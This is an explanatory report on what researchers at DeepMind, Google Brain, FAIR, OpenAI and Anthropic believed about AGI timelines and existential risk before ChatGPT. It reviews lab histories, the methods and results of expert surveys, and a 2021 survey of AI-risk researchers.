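# What researchers at leading AI labs believed about timelines and risk before 2023

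## The laboratories and the questions before November 2022

Between 2010 and 2022, five organisations did much of the research behind today's artificial intelligence (AI): DeepMind in London, and Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, OpenAI and Anthropic, all based mainly in the United States. Organisations that build the most capable AI systems of their day are now usually called frontier labs. The founders of several of these labs said they aimed to build a machine as intelligent as a human being. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that brought the subject to a mass public. People have since argued about what the labs' staff believed before then about how soon human-level AI would arrive, whether it could end or cripple humanity, what harm people might do with it, and who would control it.

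People often claim either that the labs always knew what they were building and how dangerous it was, or that nobody there took such talk seriously. Legal arguments depend on claims of this kind. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, about OpenAI's duties as a non-profit, bases part of its case on the founders' belief that the public would suffer if a profit-seeking company developed human-level AI. When Elon Musk, one of those founders, sued the organisation, OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing a selection of the founders' emails and messages from 2015 onwards. These disputes concern the beliefs of a handful of people. Hundreds of others worked at OpenAI by the end of 2022, and well over a thousand at the other labs, but no one appears to have surveyed a representative sample of them at the time.

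### The five labs

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in November 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Three months earlier, he had told a conference near San Francisco that he would discuss approaches to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hodson's 2019 magazine article, *DeepMind and Google*, described him stalling before he said the term. The company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, and Hassabis compared the project to the Apollo programme, as IBTimes UK reported. In DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), the second half of the mission had become "to advance science and benefit humanity". Google bought the company in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson, and let it run as a separate entity.

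Google already had its own AI group, Google Brain. It began in 2011 as a three-person project on training large neural networks, which are programs that learn from data by adjusting millions of numerical connections. Corrado, one of the team's co-founders, gave its mission as software, research and "deep learning in real products" in his slides *Lessons in practical machine intelligence*. In *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research*, Dean (2017) described the mission more broadly ("Make machines intelligent. Improve people's lives.") and added that researchers set their own agendas. A member of Brain could work on speech recognition or translation for years without needing an opinion about AGI. The two groups stayed separate until Google merged them into Google DeepMind in April 2023.

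Facebook set up its research lab, known as FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and one of the inventors of modern neural networks. Facebook (2019) named "systems with human-level intelligence" as one of the founding goals. In a post for the lab's fifth anniversary, Facebook described the ultimate goal more modestly, as understanding intelligence and making machines "significantly more intelligent". In Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*, LeCun described the goal as a system that is "unambiguously intelligent".

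OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of "humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. It soon needed money, however, and in 2019 it announced a company inside the non-profit that could pay investors a capped return.

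Anthropic is the youngest of the five. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and made safety research central to its purpose. Its record is short because it existed for less than two years before ChatGPT. Some of its best-known people appear earlier in OpenAI's record, so counting their opinions once for each employer would count the same people twice.

None of the labs published a consistent series of headcounts. The DeepMind figures come mostly from IT Pro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* and from Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff*, which cites a remark by Hassabis on BBC radio and a job listing. The FAIR figures come from Popular Science and from Dosu (2018), *AI research unit at Facebook to double by 2020*. The OpenAI figures come from a July 2017 email from Sutskever, a recollection by Altman in OpenAI's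 *Ten years* (2025), and a number that Observer attributed to Altman.

| Lab | 2014 to 2016 | 2017 to 2018 | 2020 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | about 100 at the sale to Google; about 350 in December 2016 | over 700 in December 2017 | over 1,000 when its 2020 results came out |
| Google Brain | over 100 by about 2016 | no figure | no figure |
| FAIR | about 45 in 2015 | 180 to 200 in October 2018 | about 400 forecast for 2020 |
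| OpenAI | about 15 in January 2016 | 55 in July 2017 | 375 in January 2023 |
| Anthropic | not yet founded | not yet founded | no figure |

These headcounts are rough. Hassabis said DeepMind had about 100 employees when Google bought it, Business Insider quoted Suleyman as saying about 120, and the December 2016 job listing implies only 70 in mid-2014. The totals also include staff who were not researchers. A little over 400 of DeepMind's 700 employees in 2017 had doctorates. The FAIR figure for 2020 is a forecast, and Sutskever's figure of 200 people at OpenAI by January 2020 was a target.

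OpenAI, which has by far the richest private record of the labs, was then one of the smallest. In the summer of 2017, when its founders were writing many of the emails that people now quote, it had 55 employees and DeepMind had several hundred.

### The terms

AGI means, roughly, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Hodson defines it similarly, as a program that performs intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The large surveys of the field mostly use a much stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone who expects software to overtake lawyers and programmers long before robots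 can replace plumbers could consistently give an early date for AGI and a much later one for HLMI.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or HLMI will arrive. It can be a single date, but a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over many years. Suppose that in 2017 a researcher put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10 per cent and the chance by 2060 at 50 per cent. A journalist could truthfully report that this researcher thought AGI might be 13 years away, or that it was as likely as not to take more than four decades. The labs' official statements seldom gave any date or probability. OpenAI wrote at its launch that the arrival of human-level AI was "hard to predict" and in its Charter that the timeline "remains uncertain", and Facebook wrote of "many more years of research".

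Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Humanity could suffer such a loss without dying out, for example under a worldwide dictatorship that no one could ever remove. AI could lead to either outcome in several ways. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. Power concentration means that one person, company or state gains lasting dominance through control of advanced AI. OpenAI's founders referred to the first two in 2015, when they wrote of the damage human-level AI might do "if built or used incorrectly". The Charter added the third, with a promise to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also described a possible race in which developers would have no time for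 safety precautions.

A researcher can easily have one of these worries without the other. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants poses no danger from misalignment, but the owner could still use it to design a weapon or to make their own rule permanent. A researcher who expects engineers to solve the problem of control may therefore worry only about who the owner will be, while a colleague who expects them to fail may think the owner's identity hardly matters.

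Believing in AGI does not mean fearing it, either. Peter Thiel, an investor who supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised and later gave money to OpenAI, spoke in 2009 about the Singularity, the futurists' word for runaway growth in machine intelligence. By Hodson's account, his biggest fear, ahead of a robot uprising, was that the Singularity would take too long to come, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline.

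### Whose beliefs

The people at the labs fell into three groups. Founders and executives chose the mission, raised the money and spoke to the press. Safety teams worked on preventing harm from advanced AI, and before 2023 they were a small part of each lab's researchers. The other researchers and engineers built the systems, ran the experiments and wrote most of the papers. It is hard to say exactly who belonged to this last group, because some people were there only temporarily. Google Brain alone hosted more than 50 interns a year, by Dean's count, and in 2016 took in 27 residents for a year of training.

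Founders left most of the vivid evidence, though they were a small fraction of the staff. OpenAI's launch statement named eleven people as founding members or co-chairs. Several had left by January 2023, but even all eleven would have made up only 3 per cent of the staff at that time. DeepMind had three founders and, by the early 2020s, more than a thousand employees. The private messages that OpenAI released in 2024 are largely between Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk. Biographers also interview founders. Mallaby (2026) spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine*, a book on DeepMind, but also drew on rivals and on Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis.

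Safety researchers are prominent for a different reason. Their job was to think and publish about what could go wrong, and many presumably took it because they were already worried. Engineers who built translation software published papers about translation, which are not evidence of whether they feared the risk or dismissed it.

Ordinary staff also had less freedom to speak. Hodson interviewed 25 sources for the article on DeepMind, including current and former employees, and most insisted on anonymity because they were not authorized to discuss the company. Some researchers there complained that they needed layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. According to Hodson, DeepMind's management thought it had to proceed carefully to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI. If so, company policy partly explains any silence from DeepMind's staff on that subject.

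The remaining evidence comes from several kinds of sources. Academics surveyed researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences, some of whom worked at the labs. A 2021 survey went to people working on AI risk, and a few polls took place inside OpenAI and DeepMind. Litigation, including a trial in 2026, made private emails public. Lab researchers published forecasts and warnings under their own names. Their conduct is also evidence, since people who resign or withhold research give something up by doing so. Journalists and former participants have since given their own accounts.

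Selection effects and framing effects both recur in this material. A selection effect occurs when the people or documents available to study differ systematically from those that are not. The emails OpenAI released in 2024 are an example, because OpenAI chose them while it was a party to a lawsuit, and parts of them are redacted. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than by the respondent's beliefs. For example, people may give inconsistent answers to "In what year will there be an even chance of AGI?" and "How likely is AGI by 2040?", although both questions concern the same probability distribution.

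Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember one's past beliefs as closer to what later happened than they were. Altman wrote in 2025 that the founders had "a deeply held conviction" and thought the work worthwhile "even with a small chance of success". That memory may be accurate, but he wrote it while running one of the most valuable companies in the world, whereas Sutskever wrote the July 2017 email without knowing how things would turn out.

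Texts can also change after publication. In the launch statement now on OpenAI's website, the founders hope AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the statement on the day of the launch for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. In that copy the phrase ends "as is possible safely", a qualification that readers of the current page would miss. OpenAI has since replaced whole documents too. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a new set of principles from Altman with less about AGI and more about power than the 2018 Charter, so the company's current priorities are a poor guide to those of its founders.

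## Large surveys of machine-learning researchers

Between 2016 and the summer of 2022, academics and independent researchers ran three large surveys asking machine-learning researchers when machines would outperform people at everything, and what the consequences would be. These surveys are the broadest evidence of what the field expected before ChatGPT, but most respondents worked at universities, and the published results do not separate frontier-lab staff from other respondents.

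### Who answered, and what they answered

All three surveys recruited authors who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 conferences, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. In late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences. Of the 524 replies, 296 contained usable forecasts. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, ran the last survey before ChatGPT, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It went to about 4,271 randomly selected authors from the 2021 conferences, and 738 replied between 12 June and 3 August 2022.

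About four in five people did not reply to each invitation. The results would be skewed if people with strong views about AI were more likely to reply, so the organisers tried to keep opinions from influencing who took part. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content. Grace and colleagues later looked up public information on 399 people who had not replied, and found that respondents had shorter careers and fewer citations on average but were otherwise fairly similar. This comparison could not show differences in opinion unrelated to career or background.

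The 2016 and 2022 surveys defined HLMI strictly, as machines that beat people at every task. Both surveys asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about a lower standard, human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that collectively do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Other things being equal, people should expect machines to meet this lower standard sooner.

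### From three numbers to one date

Each respondent gave three numbers. About half the respondents said how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The others gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for the new respondents in 2019). The analysts then fitted a cumulative gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a curve that rises from zero towards 100 per cent, and two parameters determine its shape and how far it stretches into the future. For each future year, the 2016 and 2022 analysts averaged the curves of all respondents. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50 per cent.

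The headline date may not match any respondent's opinion. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2060 and the other half gave it 10 per cent, the combined forecast would be 50 per cent by 2060, which no respondent believes. The method also cannot represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive, because a gamma curve always approaches 100 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues instead combined the answers by taking the median of each of the two parameters across all respondents, which reduces the influence of extreme answers. When they applied this method to the 2016 data, the even-odds date moved only from 2061 to 2058, so the choice of method does little to explain the results.

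The table shows the main results, along with those of a fourth survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). That survey ran in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, and covered six publication venues instead of two, so it is not evidence of what anyone believed before 2023. "Full automation of labour" is a differently worded version of the HLMI question. The last column gives the median probability that HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

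| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour | "Extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 (20%) | 2060, on the easier definition | not reported | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2059, later revised to 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The forecast date moved only from 2061 to 2059 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though in those years DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and OpenAI's GPT-3 learned to write passable prose. The forecast was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022, but six of those eight years are just the time that passed between the surveys.

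Different people answered each time, so the average could stay stable even if individuals changed their minds. To check, Zhang and colleagues also wrote to everyone who had replied in 2016, and they were able to compare 49 people's answers to the original HLMI question in both years. Those 49 people's combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076.

The change in the 49 respondents' forecasts was not statistically significant and came from only one of the two question formats, so it does not show that researchers were losing confidence in AI. Among the 27 who gave dates, the median answer for an even chance of HLMI went from 47 years in 2016 to 40 years in 2019, a slightly earlier date. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22 to 10 per cent. Both groups are so small that a few people's answers can produce either result.

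### Every task or every job

In 2016 and 2022, a random subset of respondents answered a different version of the HLMI question. They first estimated when machines could fully take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and finally estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than a human worker.

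The forecast date for full automation of labour was 77 years after the date for HLMI in the 2016 survey and 104 years after it in 2022. The two dates should be close together, because jobs consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what job could be left. Using the 2022 data, a journalist could have reported that August either that AI researchers expected machines to match humans by about 2060 or that they did not expect it until 2164.

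Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. Thinking through particular jobs may make people notice obstacles. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or assumed, despite the instructions, that employers would have to adopt the machines. Only respondents given the HLMI version were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Respondents may well have been thinking about jobs and tasks in different ways. In 2016 they put the automation of AI research between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where they had studied, although the combined forecast for machines doing *every* task was 45 years.

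Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for dates or probabilities. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports a combined HLMI forecast of 29 years among people who gave dates and 46 years among people who gave probabilities. The same effect appeared in every survey. The analysts had no evidence about which format gives better forecasts, so they used both, and the 2059 date is partly an average of the two.

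Comparing a lab employee's forecast with that of "the field" is risky because survey answers varied with the question asked. If someone at a lab said in 2022 that AGI was 25 years away, their forecast would have been only slightly earlier than those of researchers elsewhere who gave dates, but more than a century earlier than those of researchers who answered the question about occupations.

### How likely was disaster?

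Respondents in each survey divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In 2022 the median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 14 per cent. The median is a poor summary because respondents were so divided. AI Impacts reported that a quarter of them gave the worst outcome no chance, while 48 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent.

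The median of 2 per cent in 2019 is weak evidence of a dip in concern. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 0, 1, 5 or 10, so a few changed answers near the middle can move the median from one round number to the next. Zhang and colleagues scored the whole range of answers, from plus two for extremely good to minus two for extremely bad. The average was 0.59 in 2019, slightly more optimistic than the 0.52 in 2016, but the difference was not statistically significant.

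It is also unclear what "extremely bad" meant to respondents. Some may have been thinking of a dictatorship or a ruined economy rather than extinction. In 2022 the organisers therefore asked two random subsets of respondents more explicit questions. One group of 149 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group of 162 gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

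The median for the question about control should not be the higher of the two, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Grace thought the difference might be due to chance in who received which question, with the true median near the boundary between 5 and 10 per cent. But the same pattern appeared in 2023, when 1,321 people answered the general question and 661 answered the one about control. The medians were again 5 and 10 per cent, and the means were 16.2 and 19.4 per cent. With samples of that size, a gap like this would seldom arise by chance. A more likely explanation, which AI Impacts had also suggested, is the well-known bias in which a specific story about how something could happen can make it seem more probable.

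Wording can have a far larger effect than this, at least on the public. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI, some of them after seeing the odds of other rare events. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million between versions of the question. Specialists with mathematical training may be less affected by wording, but these surveys did not test them in that way.

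Answers to identical questions are more informative, because any bias from the wording should be about the same each time. In 2016 and 2022, respondents read a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a highly capable machine pursuing a slightly wrong goal will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a problem now called misalignment. Between the two surveys, the share who placed this among the most important problems in the field rose from 5 to 21 per cent, and the share who considered it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI fell from 63 to 40 per cent. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 to 69 per cent. So researchers had begun to take misalignment more seriously well before ChatGPT, even though their predicted dates for HLMI were no earlier.

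### How the forecasts have fared

It is too soon to score the HLMI forecasts. In 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2025, so its absence is only weak evidence against their forecast. But they also predicted dozens of narrower milestones, some of which can be checked.

Zhang and colleagues counted two of the 2016 milestones as met by January 2022. In July 2019 Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at poker, about two years before the date by which the 2016 respondents had given AI an even chance of doing so. In March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on a standard set of Atari games, for which the respondents' even-odds date was late 2033. Their forecast for the video game Angry Birds was too early, since they gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players by the middle of 2020 and no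 system had done so by early 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be met by then, but any number from one to seven was consistent with them, so the results did not show that the field generally overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress.

The Atari forecast also shows how little outsiders could know about work inside a lab. In 2019, only five or six months before DeepMind announced Agent57, respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching the Atari milestone by 2024. DeepMind staff who knew of the project would presumably have given an earlier date.

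Forecasts for some milestones moved far more than the HLMI date did. In 2016 respondents gave an even-odds date of about 2059 for AI that routinely chooses and proves theorems fit for top journals. In 2023 the date was 2045, almost the same as in 2022. Part of the change had come by 2019, when Zhang and colleagues found earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of the 18 milestones they compared. The date for AI that writes a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Dates moved earlier even though the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve a milestone and make it public, while the 2016 survey asked only when it would be feasible. The overall shift was statistically significant under some tests but not others.

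The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved until after ChatGPT. In October 2023 the combined date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the summer 2022 survey. The four venues added to the 2023 survey do not explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that NeurIPS and ICML authors answered very similarly to the full sample. Many researchers revised their views within about a year of ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to learn what they believed in 2022 by asking them today.

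### Looking for the labs in the data

Some lab staff took part. AI Impacts thanked the respondents who agreed to be named, including Julian Schrittwieser, then at DeepMind, and Adrien Ecoffet, then at OpenAI. But their answers are anonymous, and the reports do not show how many other lab staff took part.

The samples could not have represented all five labs. The 2016 survey went to people who had published at conferences in 2015, and OpenAI launched only in December of that year. The 2022 survey drew on papers from 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. Neither survey invited founders, managers, or engineers who did not write conference papers.

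The closest thing to a breakdown by employer is the split between academia and industry. In 2016, 82 per cent of respondents worked in academia and 21 per cent in industry, with some in both. In the 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and other respondents in when they expected human-level machine intelligence, but the estimate was so imprecise that academics' timelines could have been anywhere from about 15 per cent shorter to more than 60 per cent longer.

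The only published comparison of industry and academic researchers' views on extinction comes from the survey of October 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The median estimate was 5 per cent in both groups. Grace and colleagues treat this agreement as a sign that the result is robust, which is reasonable for researchers in general. But "industry" covers employees of any company, and the frontier labs were a small part of it. People in industry were also only 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average invitee.

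A small group can hold extreme views without leaving any trace in a median. Imagine a survey of 400 people, 20 of whom (5 per cent) work at frontier labs. Of the other 380, suppose that 150 put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, 100 put it at 5 per cent and 130 put it at 10 per cent. Now consider two possibilities for the lab staff:

- All 20 say 50 per cent. In order from lowest to highest, the 200th and 201st answers are both 5 per cent, so the median is 5 per cent.
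- All 20 say zero. The 200th and 201st answers are still 5 per cent, and so is the median.

The published median would be the same whether every respondent from the labs gave extinction a 50 per cent chance or no chance. The mean would be 7.4 per cent in the first case and 4.9 per cent in the second, but a reader could not tell from the mean which respondents had raised or lowered it.

Combined timelines are almost as insensitive to the views of lab researchers. Suppose that lab researchers make up 5 per cent of respondents and are all certain that HLMI will arrive by 2030, while the other 95 per cent together give it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060. The average for all respondents is then 52.5 per cent by 2060. In the 2019 results, the combined probability rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year around 2060. At that rate, including the lab researchers would make the 50 per cent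 date less than two years earlier.

Some subgroups gave very different forecasts. In 2016, the combined forecast for HLMI was 30 years away among respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia and 74 years away among those who had taken theirs in North America. Grace and colleagues could see this gap only because they had looked up where respondents studied. Nobody published the same comparison by employer, so a gap that large between lab staff and everyone else would have gone unnoticed.

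Some evidence suggests that researchers at leading labs held different views from the wider field. People who join an organisation whose stated aim is to build AGI probably find the idea more plausible than most of their profession does, and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had publicly forecast that human-level AI would arrive decades before the average date given in the surveys. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had thought about it little, although worry may have led the first group to think about it. This evidence is weak, and finding out required asking lab staff separately, as an internal vote at OpenAI did.

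### Trust, power and military work

The 2019 questionnaire also covered who should control AI and what researchers should refuse to build. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked respondents to suppose that various organisations could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI". Respondents rated how much they trusted each one to do so in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

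| Organisation | Average trust, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 |
| An intergovernmental research body, similar to CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| Apple | 1.05 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 0.88 |
| US military (rated by researchers in the US) | 0.73 |
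| Facebook | 0.58 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 |

OpenAI scored highest of the companies, half a year after announcing that it would take money from investors. But only about 100 to 130 people rated each company, and the scores of OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google are too close to rank with confidence. All four fall between "not too much trust" and "a fair amount". Researchers in 2019 would evidently have preferred to see a scientific association or an international body in charge of advanced AI than any of the companies building it. Facebook's score is for the whole company, and respondents may have trusted its research lab more. Some may also have rated their own employer.

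The American public answered similar questions in 2018 and differed most from the researchers on the US military. The public gave the military 1.56, among its highest scores for any institution and about double what the researchers gave it. Researchers' opinions on military work depended on the type of work. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets without further human input. Twenty per cent strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

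Zhang and colleagues also asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took up such work. Thirty-one per cent of all those asked about autonomous weapons said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. Saying this in a questionnaire is easier than doing it, and may have been especially easy for academics with secure posts. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI for analysing images, Google decided not to renew the contract. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents supported that decision and 9 per cent opposed it.

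These results do include comparisons by workplace from before ChatGPT, though again only between academia and industry. Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years, from 0 to 3. Between 35 and 53 people in industry and between 111 and 135 academics rated each issue. The average ratings for making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" were almost identical, at 2.38 in industry and 2.36 in academia. People in industry were somewhat more concerned about data privacy (2.71 against 2.50), surveillance (2.67 against 2.47) and cyber attacks (2.50 against 2.32), all forms of misuse or close to it. They were slightly less concerned about competition between the United States and China. The two groups had broadly similar attitudes to military work.

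With so many comparisons, one or two of these differences could easily be due to chance. But the results are evidence against the idea that industry researchers were much less worried about misuse than other researchers. Whether the same was true at DeepMind or OpenAI depends on how typical their staff were of industry as a whole, which the survey results don't show.

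## A 2021 survey of people working on AI risk, at OpenAI and elsewhere

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on the long-term risks of AI, and 44 replied. He invited respondents to name the organisation they worked for, and six named OpenAI. This partly separates lab staff from other respondents, which the much larger conference surveys could not do.

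Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that had warned for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Bensinger (2021) explained in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* that he wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, most of whom were suggested by Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI. He also asked a representative at each of five other organisations to pass the survey on to everyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. The five were OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a funder. Google Brain and Facebook AI Research were not on the list. Anthropic was just starting, but Bensinger later said the recipients included people from "what would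 become Anthropic", presumably some of those who had left OpenAI.

The survey's response rate of 38 per cent is an estimate, because nobody knows exactly how many people received it. Barnes posted the survey in an OpenAI chat channel with 85 members and told them to answer only if they fitted the description. Bensinger's total includes her guess at how many members fitted it, which he did not publish separately. CHAI's representative supplied a number from memory, and FHI's sent the survey to some people who arguably did not qualify.

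### The two questions

Both questions were about how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The cause in the first question was humanity not doing enough technical research on AI safety, and in the second it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended (misalignment).

For the first question, respondents compared the real future with that of a world as similar as possible except for an enormous effort on safety. Bensinger's example was ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years, well before AGI arrived. Someone who thought that even this effort would fail could give a low answer to the first question and a high one to the second. So could someone who expected researchers to find a solution and companies to ignore it. One respondent answered 20 and 90 per cent, reasoning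 that enough technical research was necessary but not sufficient.

Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher probability for the second question, 9 gave the same for both and 5 gave a higher one for the first. One respondent, who answered 10 per cent to the first question and 5 per cent to the second, reasoned that such a vast research programme might also prevent disasters unrelated to misalignment, such as nuclear war.

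The median answers were 20 per cent for the first question and 30 per cent for the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 per cent. Individual answers to both questions ran from about 2 to 98 per cent. The forty-fourth respondent gave ranges of 10 to 50 per cent and 10 to 90 per cent, saying their estimates were too unstable to narrow further.

These estimates cover more than extinction, since a future in which humanity survives and prospers could still be drastically worse than the best one available. One respondent who answered 20 per cent to both questions said the number would have been lower if only outright disaster counted. Bensinger considered losing a tenth of the future's potential value an existential catastrophe, while other writers reserve the term for losing most of it. The questions also set no deadline, so a respondent could expect AGI to take a century and still give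 a high answer.

### The answers from OpenAI

The means in this table, except in the last row, come from the figures Bensinger gave for each organisation. The last row and the ranges come from the anonymised answers, which he released as a spreadsheet.

| Stated affiliation | Respondents | Too little safety research (mean) | Misalignment (mean) | Misalignment (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 2–30% |
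| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% | 10–56% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% | 6–50% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 66–98% |
| None given | 16, plus one who gave ranges | 33% | 45% | 3–95% |

The six pairs of answers from OpenAI were 1.9 and 2 per cent, 5 and 10, 20 and 22, 15 and 30, 25 and 30, and 10 and 30. Half of the group put the risk from misalignment, the second number in each pair, at 30 per cent. The person who gave the lowest numbers still put the chance that humans would achieve AGI at around 94 per cent, and added that they took even "low" probabilities of disaster quite seriously.

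The respondent who answered 10 and 30 per cent had worked in the field for about six years and said their estimates had barely changed in the last two. Another who gave 30 per cent for misalignment had not thought about the question for very long. The third who gave that figure said the answer to the first question depended on what the hypothetical researchers did. This respondent put the risk from their absence at 15 per cent if they only wrote a blueprint that others could follow or ignore, and at about 30 per cent if they built the first AGI themselves.

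The highest probability that anyone who named OpenAI gave to misalignment was less than half the lowest from MIRI. The groups are so small that OpenAI's position below FHI in the table means little, but the difference from MIRI is harder to dismiss because it is so large. An average for "AI safety researchers" hides that difference and depends on how many MIRI staff reply.

Five of the six said they had done a lot of technical safety research. The sixth ticked neither that box nor the one for governance and strategy, though the invitation was meant only for people who worked on long-term AI topics. The answers therefore give the opinions of OpenAI's safety researchers and perhaps one colleague close to them. The invitation was not meant for the engineers who trained its models or built its products, unless they had also worked on such topics.

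Seventeen respondents left the affiliation field blank. Some of them may have worked at OpenAI, and the people who had recently left it may also have left the field blank because they had no employer to name. The seventeen gave a median of 35 per cent for misalignment, against 26 per cent for the six who named OpenAI. If several of the seventeen were current OpenAI staff, the lower figure could understate how much risk the lab's safety researchers saw.

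No respondent said they worked at DeepMind. Perhaps nobody there replied, but up to seventeen people from DeepMind could have answered without saying where they worked. Hodson had found that the company's staff were wary of being named, so they may have left the optional field empty. The survey therefore doesn't show whether DeepMind's safety researchers considered the risk negligible or agreed with the median. In 2022, members of DeepMind's alignment team did record their opinions on arguments about AI risk.

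### A failed prediction and the people who did not reply

Bensinger ran the survey partly to test his own estimate of what safety researchers believed. In 2017, after talking to a researcher outside MIRI, he had estimated that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would see a more than 10 per cent chance that researchers would fail to solve some technical safety problem and the future would permanently lose much of its value. He repeated the estimate in an online argument shortly before the survey, and wrote the first question to resemble it.

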